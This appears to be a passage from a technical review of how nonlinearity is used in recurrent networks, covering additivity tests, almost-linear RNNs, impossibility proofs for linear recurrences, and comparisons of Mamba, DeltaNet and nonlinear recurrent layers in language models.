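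### Networks trained to add and to multiply

Changing only the target isolates the effect of the task more directly. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) trained ten recurrent networks per task on 16 noisy inputs in four groups of four. (This Sharma is not the author of the delay-task study.) Over five steps, each network had to estimate the average of each group, differences between groups, running sums of the averages, or running products, such as the first average times the second.

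A path map shows how each network routed its inputs. It sums the strengths of all paths from input to output through the weights, reducing the contribution of longer paths. This sum resembles the unrolled equation for a linear network, in which older inputs are multiplied by powers of the recurrent matrix. The path map correlated with the theoretically best map at 0.99 for averaging and subtraction, 0.94 for addition and 0.92 for multiplication. The recurrent weights alone correlated with the theoretically best map at 0.24 or less.

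The correlation of 0.92 for the multiplication task describes only the first target, μ₁, the only output that requires no multiplication. It therefore does not show that a linear map can explain multiplication. No linear solution exists for this task, so Sharma and colleagues used the average slope of each target with respect to each input. The slope of μ₁μ₂ with respect to μ₁ is μ₂, which averages zero because the group averages are negative as often as positive. Only μ₁ has a non-zero average slope.

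An additive network could predict the products no better than a constant could. The best estimate of μ₁μ₂ from either average alone is zero, whatever that average's value, so no sum of a function of μ₁ and a function of μ₂ explains any of the product's variance. The networks came close to the lowest possible error, so they must have combined the averages non-additively, but only a measurement of D or of capacity for products could show how.

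A tanh network whose hidden state starts at zero also needs biases for this task, because without them a linear readout cannot compute the product of two inputs from that state.

The networks that averaged, subtracted and added were trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the recurrent weights to the error, but the networks that multiplied were not. This penalty, rather than the task, may also explain some of the differences between them.

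### How the cost of weights and activity changes the solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, showed how much such costs can matter. Their network receives one brief pulse of strength z and must output z after a delay τ. An additive network can do this, and many different weight matrices give a perfect answer. To choose between them, they minimised

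total squared activity + λ × total squared weights,

while requiring the output to be correct at time τ. Time is in units of the single-unit time constant.

For a linear network, a large λ penalizes weights heavily, and the best solution has rank one, with the input, recurrent and readout weights all along the same direction. For delays of at least one time constant, the network holds the stimulus along this direction with almost no decay, like a line attractor. When λ is small, the weight penalty is light, so the best solutions use larger weights to keep activity low until the output is due. The stimulus passes through a chain of activity patterns, growing at each stage, and reaches the readout direction when the output is due. With N units, the activity penalty is at least τ/N, and a suitable chain of many units achieves about πτ/N.

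Lower activity makes the network more sensitive to noise. Qian and Pehlevan proved that a measure of activity times a measure of noise sensitivity is at least τ², where τ is the delay. For example, a chain with 50 units and a delay of 5 has an activity of about 0.31, so its noise sensitivity is at least 80. Another network of the same size and delay could have a value of 5 for both measures.

All these linear networks are additive, so the choice of penalty affects how they store the stimulus but not D. In nonlinear networks, it can also affect additivity. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 80 tanh units to remember a pulse of +1 or −1. When the penalty on weights was large, the networks stored the two stimuli as separate stable fixed points. Below a critical value of λ, these fixed points disappeared, and the networks used high-rank connections and transient activity instead.

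When the stored states are stable, as in the network that stores three bits, a second positive pulse has no lasting effect. With no noise or biases, R(0) is zero, so D for two positive pulses settles at 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The task never presents two pulses, so its targets do not require this residual. A network without stable states lacks this source of non-additivity, but its tanh units can still produce a residual while activity lasts. Qian and Pehlevan did not measure D, but a paired-pulse test on both kinds of network would show how much the cost affects it.

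Ordinary training favours one side of this trade-off. For the linear recall task, Qian and Pehlevan showed that gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the same aligned, rank-one solution as training with an explicit penalty on weights, provided the recurrent weights stay within the stable range. Real circuits may strike a different balance. When Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one summary signal from the motor cortex of mice during a memory task, networks trained at either extreme of λ predicted the later part of the signal poorly. Networks trained with an intermediate λ and some noise did better. In these networks, as in the mice, activity patterns that account for little variance strongly influenced choice.

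Studies of recurrent networks train with different penalties, often without examining how the choice affects the result. The double-reach networks, for instance, were trained with a penalty on squared firing rates, which may have contributed to their multiplicative coding. Retraining a network under several penalties, while keeping the task and accuracy the same, can show how much of a residual depends on the penalty. Under any penalty, a network that stays within ε of its targets has an output residual of at least V − 4ε.

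## Varying the number of nonlinear units

The targets of a task can show that no additive network will solve it, but not how much nonlinearity a successful network needs. One way to find out is to train networks that differ only in how many of their units are nonlinear. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) does this for tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to working memory. It uses the almost-linear recurrent network, which *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) introduced to model chaotic systems with as few nonlinear units as possible.

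### The almost-linear network

The network has M units, and a ReLU acts on only P of them:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + W Φ(h(t)) + B x(t) + c

Φ leaves the first M − P units unchanged and replaces the activity h of each of the other P units with max(h, 0). The diagonal matrix A gives each rectified unit an extra connection to its own unrectified activity. Here x(t) is the input after any encoding, and the readout is linear. M stays fixed while P varies from 0 to M, so differences in performance cannot come from the number of state variables.

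At each step, one can write 1 for every rectified unit whose activity is positive and 0 for every other rectified unit. The resulting binary code identifies a region of the state space. With P = 2 there are four regions, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and in general there are at most 2ᴾ. Within a region, the update is exactly

h(t+1) = (A + WG) h(t) + B x(t) + c,

where G is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each inactive rectified unit and 1 for every other unit. The matrix A + WG is the Jacobian, and it is the same throughout the region, so this description involves no approximation.

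In the paired-input test, the residual D is exactly zero if all four runs have the same code at every step, because they then pass through the same sequence of affine updates. This holds even if the code changes during the run. D can first become nonzero only at a step where the codes differ between runs.

### Reviews, digits and spoken words

On film reviews, accuracy did not differ significantly between P = 0 and P = 100 (t = −1.34, p = 0.20). One slow pattern with an eigenvalue near 1 accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, much like the line attractor in earlier sentiment networks. The accuracy comparison does not rule out a small benefit from nonlinearity. Interactions between words added about two percentage points of accuracy in the review networks that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied.

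Brenner and Koppe also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels presented one at a time. Networks with a moderate number of rectified units (intermediate P) were slightly more accurate, and fully nonlinear networks did worse than these. The activity for each digit tended to end in its own group of neighbouring regions. The largest eigenvalues were close to 1 in all of these regions but differed slightly between them, so activity for different digits gradually moved apart. Networks trained on spoken words showed a similar pattern.

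### One rectified unit in the copy task

In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols of four possible kinds, waits 200 steps, and must reproduce the sequence after a cue. The table shows the average results of 50-unit networks on this task and two others.

| Task | Measure | P = 0 | P = 3 | P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | symbols recalled correctly | 58% | 92% | 39% |
| Addition | mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
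| Context-dependent integration | accuracy | 50% | about 95% | about 95% |

Even networks with a single rectified unit often achieved perfect recall. In one such network, the unit had one sign during the delay and the other while the network was taking in or reproducing symbols. During the delay, the state followed a long, complicated path within one region. The stored sequence determined where the state joined this path, and therefore where it was when the cue arrived.

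Despite the failure at P = 0, the task with a fixed delay does not require a nonlinearity. The correct output at each recall step is the symbol that arrived a fixed number of steps earlier, so an additive memory is enough. In *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) constructed a linear recurrence that rotates the stored symbols so that each returns to its original direction at the step when it must be output.

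A simpler construction needs only 32 linear units, arranged in four rings of eight, one ring for each kind of symbol. An arriving symbol sets the first unit of its ring to 1, and every step moves all activity one place around the rings. After eight symbols, the rings hold the whole sequence, which keeps circulating during the delay. The readout takes its input from the place the first symbol reaches when recall begins, and the other symbols then pass through that place in order. The cue is unnecessary because its timing never changes.

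A perfect linear solution therefore fits easily into 50 units, but training did not produce one. Brenner and Koppe tried linear networks of several sizes with several strengths of regularisation, and accuracy stayed between 40 and 70 per cent. They note that such linear solutions are fragile because their eigenvalues must lie almost exactly on the unit circle. The rectified unit may have made a solution easier to find or more robust, but the task can be solved without a rectified unit.

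A random delay changes this conclusion. Suppose the stored sequence begins with either AB or BA, and the cue came either one or two steps ago. The correct output is A for AB with the recent cue and for BA with the earlier one, and B in the other two cases. This is the exclusive-or function, so no additive network can get all four cases right, even if it chooses the symbol with the highest score. In Brenner and Koppe's experiments with random delays, accuracy rose steeply with the first few rectified units and peaked at intermediate P. Successful networks still stored the sequence within one region but passed through several during recall. The codes alone predicted the current symbol with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent by chance.

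### Why a linear network cannot solve the addition problem

In the addition problem, the network receives a random value v(t) and a mark m(t) at each of 100 steps. The mark is 1 at two steps and 0 at all others. At the end, the network must output the sum of the two marked values.

Brenner and Koppe proved that this is impossible at P = 0. Unrolling a linear network gives a final output of

y = Σ [α(t) v(t) + β(t) m(t)] + γ.

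The coefficients α(t) and β(t) depend on the network's weights and the time since the input arrived, and γ comes from the bias and the starting state. None of them depends on the inputs. But the value at step t has to count fully when that step is marked and not at all otherwise. Because the marked steps change from trial to trial, α(t) would have to be 1 in some trials and 0 in others, but it is fixed.

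The terms β(t) m(t) cannot remove the error. Suppose four trials differ only in the value at step 5, which is 0 or 1, and the position of the second mark, which is step 5 or step 6. The value at step 6 is 0 in all four trials. The second mark adds 1 to the correct answer only if it falls on step 5 and the value there is 1, so V = 1. By the V/4 bound, any linear network is wrong by at least 0.25 on at least one of these trials.

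The lowest possible average error of an additive network can be calculated similarly. The marks always fell in the first 50 steps, so if each of these steps is equally likely to be marked, each value has a 2/50 chance of being marked. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. The best additive estimate, 0.04 times the sum of the first 50 values, lowers this only to 0.160. The trained linear networks had an error of 0.15 ± 0.01, which is consistent with this limit.

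Brenner and Koppe also removed the activation functions from two larger architectures, a linear Transformer and the state-space model S4. These "fully linear" versions solved the addition problem, with errors of about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Brenner and Koppe attribute this to the multiple layers, which give the network access to more of the sequence. But a stack of affine layers is still affine, so the proof applies to it too. Both architectures must therefore contain some other nonlinear operation. The Transformer's attention, for example, is nonlinear because it multiplies different functions of the input together.

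### A one-unit gate

A single rectified unit is enough to solve the addition problem exactly. Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, give the weights for a network with one rectified unit r and one linear unit s:

r(t+1) = v(t) + m(t) − 1

s(t+1) = s(t) + max(r(t), 0)

The unit r acts as a gate and s keeps the running total. The table shows both units in a four-step example. The total appears one step after r because s uses the previous value of r.

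| Value | Mark | r after this input | Code | Total one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |

An unmarked value leaves r at or below zero, so the ReLU blocks it. A mark cancels the bias of −1, so the value passes through unchanged. A marked value of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the total. The value without the mark, the mark with a value of 0, and the absence of both each add nothing, so D = 0.8. For values between 0 and 1 and marks of 0 or 1, the rectified unit computes the exact product of the value and the mark. It does not do so outside that range, where an unmarked value of 1.5, for example, would add 0.5 to the total instead of 0.

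Networks trained by Brenner and Koppe used a similar strategy. A network with P = 2 entered a separate region only at the two marked steps. Its output rose steadily throughout the trial, and each marked value shifted it upward without changing its slope, so it reached the correct sum at the last step. Training often failed with P = 1, even though Schmidt and colleagues' weights solve the problem exactly.

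### Reversing a decision rule

In the context-dependent integration task, the network receives a cue followed by 100 noisy inputs. The cue determines whether the network must report the sign of the inputs' sum or the opposite sign. Linear networks stayed at 50 per cent accuracy however many units they had, while a network with one linear and one rectified unit reached up to 96 per cent.

A simplified example shows how one rectified unit can reverse the effect of every input. Suppose a context signal k is 1 or −1 throughout the trial, and each input x lies between −1 and 1. If the rectified unit receives x + k, its output is x + 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. At each step, a linear unit can then add 2 × this output − x − (1 + k) to its running total. Ignoring the one-step delay, the total changes by x in the first context and by −x in the second. In the trained network, the cue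 appeared only at the start, so the rectified unit also had to stay on the correct side of zero after the cue ended. It was positive in one context and mostly negative in the other.

Linear networks cannot solve this task completely, but they could exceed 50 per cent accuracy. An additive score that follows the evidence in one context and always gives the same answer in the other would be correct in 75 per cent of trials. Ordinary training does not produce such a score because it minimises a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. For a balanced task of this kind, the additive score with the lowest loss is the same for every input.

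Brenner and Koppe ran a related experiment using recordings from a rat that responded to either the location or the pitch of a sound, depending on the current rule. In their summary, they report that linear networks performed at chance on this task too, but in their detailed results they report about 87 per cent accuracy for linear networks trained to reproduce both the rat's choices and its neural activity. These networks responded "go" to every sound that was on the left or low in pitch, whatever the rule. Under each rule, this strategy is wrong for one of the four combinations of location and pitch. Combined sounds appeared in two of the four blocks of trials, so the strategy would score 87.5 per cent if all conditions were equally common. A linear network can therefore perform well overall even when it fails on the trials that require an interaction.

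### Eleven tasks and the amount of training data

In another experiment, Brenner and Koppe trained each network on eleven cognitive tasks at once. Linear networks solved only two. Several tasks came in pairs, such as moving towards a remembered stimulus and moving in the opposite direction. A linear network can learn either task in a pair, but not both, because the task cue would have to reverse the effect of the stimulus. Adding one rectified unit improved performance on nearly all the tasks, and the same boundary in state space separated several of the pairs.

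The best number of rectified units depended on the amount of training data. With 20 training examples per task, networks with 1 to 8 rectified units did much better on most tasks than either linear or fully nonlinear networks. With 50 examples, the best range was 4 to 16. With 500, fully nonlinear networks did best, although those with 2 to 8 rectified units remained competitive.

To explain this pattern, Brenner and Koppe measured how often the network visited each region during each task. Related tasks shared regions when few units were rectified, but when all 64 were rectified, each task used almost entirely separate regions. They suggest that sharing makes small networks of regions more efficient with limited data, because an operation learned on one task is available to the others. The overlap between regions supports this explanation but is not a direct test of it.

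### Composing commands

In the SCAN benchmark, a network must translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "run opposite left after walk right" becomes "turn right, walk, turn left, turn left, run". Brenner and Koppe used one almost-linear network to read the command and another to produce the actions, each with 128 units.

| Units rectified in the encoder | Units rectified in the decoder | Whole sequences correct |
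|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20–30% |
| 32 | 32 | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 128 | about 96% |
| 0 | 64 | up to 99% |
| any number | 0 | below 80% |

A fully linear system fails when commands can use either "and" or "after". "Walk and jump" begins with walking, but "walk after jump" begins with jumping. Swapping the verbs changes which action comes first in both commands. The first action is therefore the exclusive-or of the verb order and the choice of "and" or "after", which no additive system can compute.

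A linear encoder can work with a nonlinear decoder because the nonlinearity can come after the encoder has stored the command. In a network with a fully nonlinear encoder and only four rectified units in the decoder, longer commands started the decoder in different regions depending on whether they contained "and" or "after". The test commands were a random 20 per cent of all commands, so high accuracy does not show that the networks could handle a word or construction systematically left out of training.

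### Sufficient nonlinearity and used nonlinearity

Limiting the number of nonlinear units shows how much nonlinearity is sufficient, but an ordinary network has no such limit and may use much more than it needs. On the copy task, the best network with P = 3 recalled every symbol and spent most of its time in a few regions, while the best network with P = 50 spread its activity over hundreds of regions and recalled only 48 per cent of the symbols. On addition, the best network overall was fully nonlinear but used only a few regions for gating, whereas the worst fully nonlinear network spread its activity over many. Networks with the same P, trained on the same task, can therefore use their nonlinear units very differently.

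P also does not measure the size of the residual. The single unit in the addition gate produces D = 0.8, while 50 rectified units that never change sign produce no residual. Brenner and Koppe found that fully nonlinear networks often moved some of their units far from zero, where a ReLU behaves linearly.

In an ordinary ReLU network, one can count the units that behave nonlinearly by recording the sign of each unit's total input over all the runs of interest. If a unit's sign never changes, replacing its ReLU with the identity (if positive) or zero (if negative) leaves every response unchanged. The number of units whose sign does change is an upper limit on how many nonlinear units the network uses for those inputs. This count may overstate the non-additivity of the output, because the residuals of different units can cancel, as they do in ReLU integrators. The paired-input test is still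 needed to measure the non-additivity left after this cancellation.

In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) raise a separate problem with training networks at ever smaller P. A failure can mean either that the network has too few nonlinear units or that training did not find a solution. They first trained networks with ten rectified units, then gradually made selected units linear while retraining the network to follow its original activity. The table compares this method with training small networks directly, where success means solving the task with the smallest possible set of regions.

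| Task | Rectified units remaining | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing two bits | 4 | 48% | 92% |
| Storing three bits | 6 | 29% | 78% |

Counting fixed points gives a lower limit on P that does not depend on training. A region with affine dynamics cannot contain two isolated fixed points, so a network with Q isolated fixed points needs at least Q regions. P rectified units create at most 2^P regions, so P must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up. Storing two bits requires four stable states and therefore at least two rectified units. If the network must also reproduce the five unstable fixed points between those states in the standard solution, it has nine fixed points and needs at least four units. Meeting this limit is not sufficient, because a network can have enough regions and still lack the right dynamics.

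Tamura and Tanaka's method comes closer to testing which parts of a trained network are redundant. But they retrain the network after making units linear, so their results, too, concern how much nonlinearity is enough rather than how much the original network used.

### Nonlinear work before the recurrence

P counts only the nonlinear units in the recurrence, so a network with P = 0 can still respond non-additively if its encoder is nonlinear. Henaff and colleagues solved the addition problem with a single linear recurrent unit by applying the ReLU to the input:

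h(t) = h(t−1) + max(v(t) + m(t) − 1, 0)

This is the same gate as before, but in the encoder instead of the recurrence. Brenner and Koppe's impossibility proof does not apply to it, because the proof relies on the value and mark entering the network linearly.

The encoders in Brenner and Koppe's classification experiments differed in how much they could combine inputs nonlinearly before the recurrence. For film reviews, a small feedforward network processed each word's vector. If it treats each word separately, the words' contributions to the scores still add at P = 0. For digits and speech, convolutional layers combined neighbouring time steps. With activation functions between them, such layers can compute interactions between nearby inputs before the recurrence. The speech encoder also started from spectral features that depend nonlinearly on the sound wave.

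High accuracy at P = 0 therefore shows that the recurrence can add up encoded inputs, but the whole network may still be non-additive in the original inputs. An experimenter can separate the encoder's contribution from the recurrence's by running the paired-input test on the encoder's output and then on the hidden state. Brenner and Koppe kept the readout linear so that it could not perform the nonlinear computation instead of the recurrence. A nonlinear readout could do so, as in large sequence models with linear recurrence.

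### Poor performance with many nonlinear units

A network with P = 50 can in principle do anything a network with P = 3 can, since a rectified unit with a large enough bias is linear over a limited range. When it performs worse, the cause must be in training. On the copy task, the loss of fully nonlinear networks jumped irregularly during training, and their gradients were large throughout. On addition, training and test errors had a correlation of 0.995, so overfitting does not explain the differences between networks.

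Part of the fully nonlinear networks' disadvantage may come from the regularisation. Following Schmidt and colleagues, Brenner and Koppe used a penalty that encouraged half of the units to keep their activity from one step to the next, without input from the other units. In a sparse network, most of these units are linear and can store positive and negative values equally well. In a fully nonlinear network, the same penalty makes a unit hold its value only while that value is positive. Brenner and Koppe acknowledge that a different initialisation or regularisation might narrow the gap.

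The starting weights matter even when the recurrence is linear. Henaff and colleagues found that networks with a linear recurrence learned the copy task easily from random orthogonal weights, which rotate the state without changing its length, but had difficulty starting from the identity matrix. The reverse was true for addition. Brenner and Koppe started from small random weights, and their regularisation favoured connections like the identity, which suit addition better than copying. Varying the strength of the regularisation did not solve the copy task at P = 0, but a different initialisation might have lowered the number of rectified units that seemed necessary.

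Later results also suggest that optimisation difficulties depend on the method. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compared three recurrent architectures on copying and addition tasks with sequences of up to 250 steps. A standard network diverged and an orthogonal one did not reliably solve either task, but a network built on a shift construction solved both. *ParaRNN* (2025) found that classical nonlinear recurrent networks could compete with modern architectures at large scale when a parallel method was used to train them efficiently. A decline at high P in one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence against nonlinear recurrence in general.

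## Recurrent layers that are linear by design

Many current sequence models, including S4, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, use a recurrence that is linear in the hidden state, like an almost-linear network with no rectified units. Unlike attention, which stores every past token, these layers need a fixed amount of memory however long the text is. Linearity makes them much faster to train than older recurrent networks.

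### Why linearity speeds up training

A standard recurrent network has to finish one step before it can start the next. In a linear recurrence, two successive updates merge into one of the same form. If the first turns h into A₁h + b₁ and the second turns h into A₂h + b₂, together they turn h into

A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This parallel scan needs about 20 rounds for a million steps. If each update were wrapped in a tanh, merging two would put one tanh inside another, and further merges would deepen the nesting.

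The scan only requires each update to be linear in h. The matrices can change from step to step and depend on the input, because the whole input sequence is available in advance during training. Many "linear" layers use input-dependent matrices, so they are not additive in their inputs.

### Fixed and input-dependent matrices

S4 uses fixed matrices:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

The unrolled form of a linear recurrent layer contains no products of inputs, so D is zero for every pair of input sequences. If a model built from such layers responds non-additively, the operations around those layers are the cause.

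In Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, the input also selects the matrix:

h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t−1) + B x(t)

Mamba's matrix is diagonal, and its entries set how much of each part of the state is kept at each step. DeltaNet's matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where the number β and the vector k depend on the input. If k has length 1, this matrix removes a fraction β of the state's component along k, which makes room for new content.

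A single unit is enough to show the effect on additivity. Let h(t) = (1 − x(t)) h(t−1) + x(t), starting from zero, so that a strong input overwrites the memory. After two steps,

h₂ = (1 − x₂)x₁ + x₂.

A network that its designers call linear can fail the additivity test. The unit's response is x₁ to the first input alone, x₂ to the second alone, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ to both. D, the combined response minus the sum of the separate responses, is therefore −x₁x₂. With both inputs at 0.5, the combined response is 0.75 and D is −0.25, a third of the combined response in magnitude. When each input is either 0 or 1, the unit computes OR.

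More generally, suppose that a pulse a arrives at a resting layer and a pulse b follows k steps later. When b arrives,

D = [A(b) − A(0)] A(0)ᵏ⁻¹ B a.

D is proportional to the first pulse, and it depends on the second pulse in the same way the matrix does. In a tanh unit that adds its inputs, D ≈ −ab(a+b). Doubling a from 0.1 to 0.2 while b stays at 0.1 therefore triples D.

A fixed A does not guarantee additivity if other parts of the layer depend on the input. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, give the basic form of linear attention, which has a matrix H as its state:

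H(t) = H(t−1) + k(t) v(t)ᵀ

y(t) = H(t)ᵀ q(t)

The vectors k, v and q all depend on the current input. In a one-dimensional version with k = v = q = x, the state after two steps is x₁² + x₂², so the contributions from the two steps add. The output is x₂(x₁² + x₂²), which gives D = x₁²x₂, or 0.125 for two inputs of 0.5. The two inputs interact in the output because the second determines how the layer reads out what the first one stored.

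### Testing linearity in the state

These layers respond additively to disturbances of the hidden state when the input sequence is fixed. To test this, the experimenter does four runs with the same inputs, adding a vector u, a vector v, both, or neither to the hidden state just before one step, and then applies the usual formula for D to the four resulting states. In the one-unit example with x₂ = 0.5, disturbances of 0.2 and 0.4 before the second step raise h₂ by 0.1 and 0.2 separately and by 0.3 together, so D is zero.

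| Recurrence | D for two inputs | D for two disturbances of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed matrices | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, input-dependent matrices | usually not 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, such as tanh or GRU | usually not 0 | usually not 0 |

An input-dependent linear layer passes the disturbance test because the input sequence alone determines its matrices. A GRU usually fails because its gates also depend on the hidden state.

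### Problems that linear recurrences cannot solve

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* studies what a network of fixed size can compute as its input grows longer. It proves that models built from linear recurrent layers can solve only problems in a class called PNC¹, even if the matrices depend on the input and nonlinear feedforward layers separate the recurrent ones. For these problems, a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications can compute a number whose sign gives the answer, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with input length.

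A single nonlinear recurrent layer can solve harder problems. If its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve a problem that is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. (A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.) With much higher precision, it can solve a problem complete for P, the class solvable in polynomial time. In these proofs, the layer updates its state with a small multi-layer ReLU network, not a single activation function.

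The separation assumes that PNC¹ is smaller than L, or smaller than P in the high-precision case. The same kind of assumption implies that nonlinear recurrence unavoidably takes longer to compute in parallel. For a million tokens, logarithmic depth is about 20, while nonlinear recurrence appears to need depth on the order of the logarithm squared, or about 400.

In the L-complete problem, the network must report whether a path leads from one given node of a graph to another. The edges arrive in order of their starting nodes, and at most one edge leaves each node. The network can keep track of the node it has reached and, when an edge from i to j arrives, move to j only if the current node is i. This step compares the state with the input, whereas in a linear recurrence the input selects a matrix that applies to every state alike. A linear layer could still handle a graph of limited size by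 giving each node its own dimension, but a layer of fixed size runs out of dimensions as the graph grows.

In the experiments, the networks trained on graphs of up to 100 nodes. All did well on new graphs in that range, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed nearly perfect up to 300 nodes. DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a Transformer became much less accurate on the larger graphs. This agrees with the theory, though the theorem does not give the size at which a particular linear model must fail, and training may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

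Linear layers also differ in what they can compute in theory. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can multiply a long series of 3-by-3 matrices with four layers, which is enough to solve a PNC¹-complete problem. S4 and Mamba belong to a smaller class that also contains Transformers. In training, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network learned matrix multiplication almost perfectly, while Mamba and the Transformer did poorly.

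The additivity test cannot distinguish linear from nonlinear recurrence, because tasks for both require interactions between inputs. For example, the edges 1→2 and 2→3 connect node 1 to node 3 only when both are present, so V = 1.

### Multiplication and depth

A linear recurrence with input-dependent matrices can solve parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of −1s. The recurrence h(t) = x(t) h(t−1) is linear in the state and solves it with one unit that starts at 1, because every −1 reverses the unit's sign. *ParaRNN* reports that single-layer networks with nonlinear GRU or LSTM recurrence solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 scored 51 per cent, and attributes the failure to Mamba-2's linearity. Mishra and colleagues cite a more specific explanation, that a linear recurrence cannot solve parity if its matrices have only positive eigenvalues, as Mamba's typically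 do. DeltaNet's eigenvalue along k is 1 − β, so letting β reach 2 lowers it to −1, which reverses the state's component along k. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) likewise lists DeltaNet variants with negative eigenvalues among the models that can track a state through an ordered series of updates.

Stacking linear layers with fixed matrices leaves the response additive but lengthens the memory. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with L layers of n units can reproduce an input at most L(n−1) steps late. For a 30-step delay, a single layer needs 31 units and 1,023 parameters, while three layers of 11 units need 649 parameters in total.

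If each layer multiplies its input by its state, adding layers also produces more complicated interactions. Suppose the first layer computes g(t) = x(t) g(t−1) and the second computes h(t) = g(t) h(t−1), both starting at 1. After two steps, the first layer holds x₁x₂ and the second holds x₁²x₂. A single layer of this type can only multiply different inputs together, but two layers can also produce powers of one input. Lizaire and colleagues proved that each additional layer lets the network compute functions it could not compute before.

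They also proved that activation functions between layers cannot, in general, replace multiplication within the recurrence. One multiplicative layer can compute some functions, for sequences of any length, that no fixed stack of linear recurrences with fixed matrices and nonlinearities only between the layers can compute. In their parity experiment, with sequences of 20 steps, networks with tanh only between layers failed with one or two layers but came close to zero error with four or eight. A single layer with tanh inside the recurrence succeeded with fewer than 20 units.

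Lizaire and colleagues say the result holds for arbitrarily complex activation functions, but parity is a counterexample. A linear recurrence can count the −1s, and cos(π × count) is 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. The output of a fixed number of tanh or ReLU units applied to the count cannot keep alternating as the count grows, so the result is more convincing for the activation functions that networks normally use.

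Recurrence may also reduce the need for depth. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent language models performed best with two or four layers, while non-recurrent models with about the same compute per token kept improving up to 16 or 32 layers.

### Nonlinear recurrence in language models

Two recent lines of work have made nonlinear recurrence practical for large language models. *ParaRNN* trains nonlinear recurrent layers in parallel by guessing all the hidden states at once, linearising the update around the guess, and solving the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan. Repeating this three times was enough in every case. To reduce the compute needed to multiply the matrices, *ParaRNN* limits each unit's recurrent connections to that unit's own state.

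At about 7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 8.62, compared with 9.16 for the LSTM, 9.19 for the GRU and 9.55 for a Transformer. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, so the nonlinear LSTM and GRU did better than the Transformer but worse than Mamba-2, whose recurrence is linear.

Mishra and colleagues argue that nonlinear networks have lagged behind because their hidden states are too small. Their M²RNN layer has a matrix as its state and updates it in two stages:

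Z(t) = tanh(H(t−1)W + k(t)v(t)ᵀ)

H(t) = f(t)H(t−1) + (1 − f(t))Z(t)

The forget gate f depends only on the input, and W is fixed after training. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for models with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of which are active for each token.

| Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers only | With attention in one layer out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 13.10 |
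| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 13.51 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 13.00 |
| GRU | 14.80 | – |

M²RNN achieved this with a state one-third the size of the two linear models' states. In the model with attention, replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer with an M²RNN layer lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by at most 6 per cent.

Mishra and colleagues attribute the improvement in models with attention to the nonlinear update, but they did not test a version without the tanh. M²RNN also differs from the linear layers in its gate and its transition matrix. In smaller models, adding a forget gate to an ordinary recurrent network lowered perplexity from 33.45 to 26.95, enlarging the state without a gate lowered it to 26.41, and doing both lowered it to 22.97. Since these effects are so large, the difference of 0.1 between M²RNN and Mamba-2 could easily come from something other than the tanh.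 A better control would replace the tanh with the identity, restrict W so that the state stays bounded, and keep everything else the same.

The benefit was also uneven. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, one M²RNN layer raised the average score of the Gated DeltaNet model with attention from 23.1 to 30.4 but lowered that of the corresponding Mamba-2 model from 18.8 to 13.1. Five M²RNN layers raised the Mamba-2 model's score to 22.7.

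*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about small differences between layers. By default, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention, another linear layer, have different state sizes and divide parameters differently between the recurrence and the rest of the block. The paper equalises both and reports that simple mixing of nearby tokens then rivals more elaborate recurrent updates. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) also matches parameters and state size when comparing recurrent layers, and each layer's main state holds 262,144 numbers.

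The evidence for nonlinear recurrence is stronger on tasks that require tracking a state. Mishra and colleagues trained networks to follow successive rearrangements of three objects over 128 steps. M²RNN and a GRU were at least 99.5 per cent accurate at 512 steps. Gated DeltaProduct, a linear network that can represent the task in theory, was nearly perfect up to 256 steps but failed on longer sequences. Training did not find the solution, as also happened with linear networks on the copy task.

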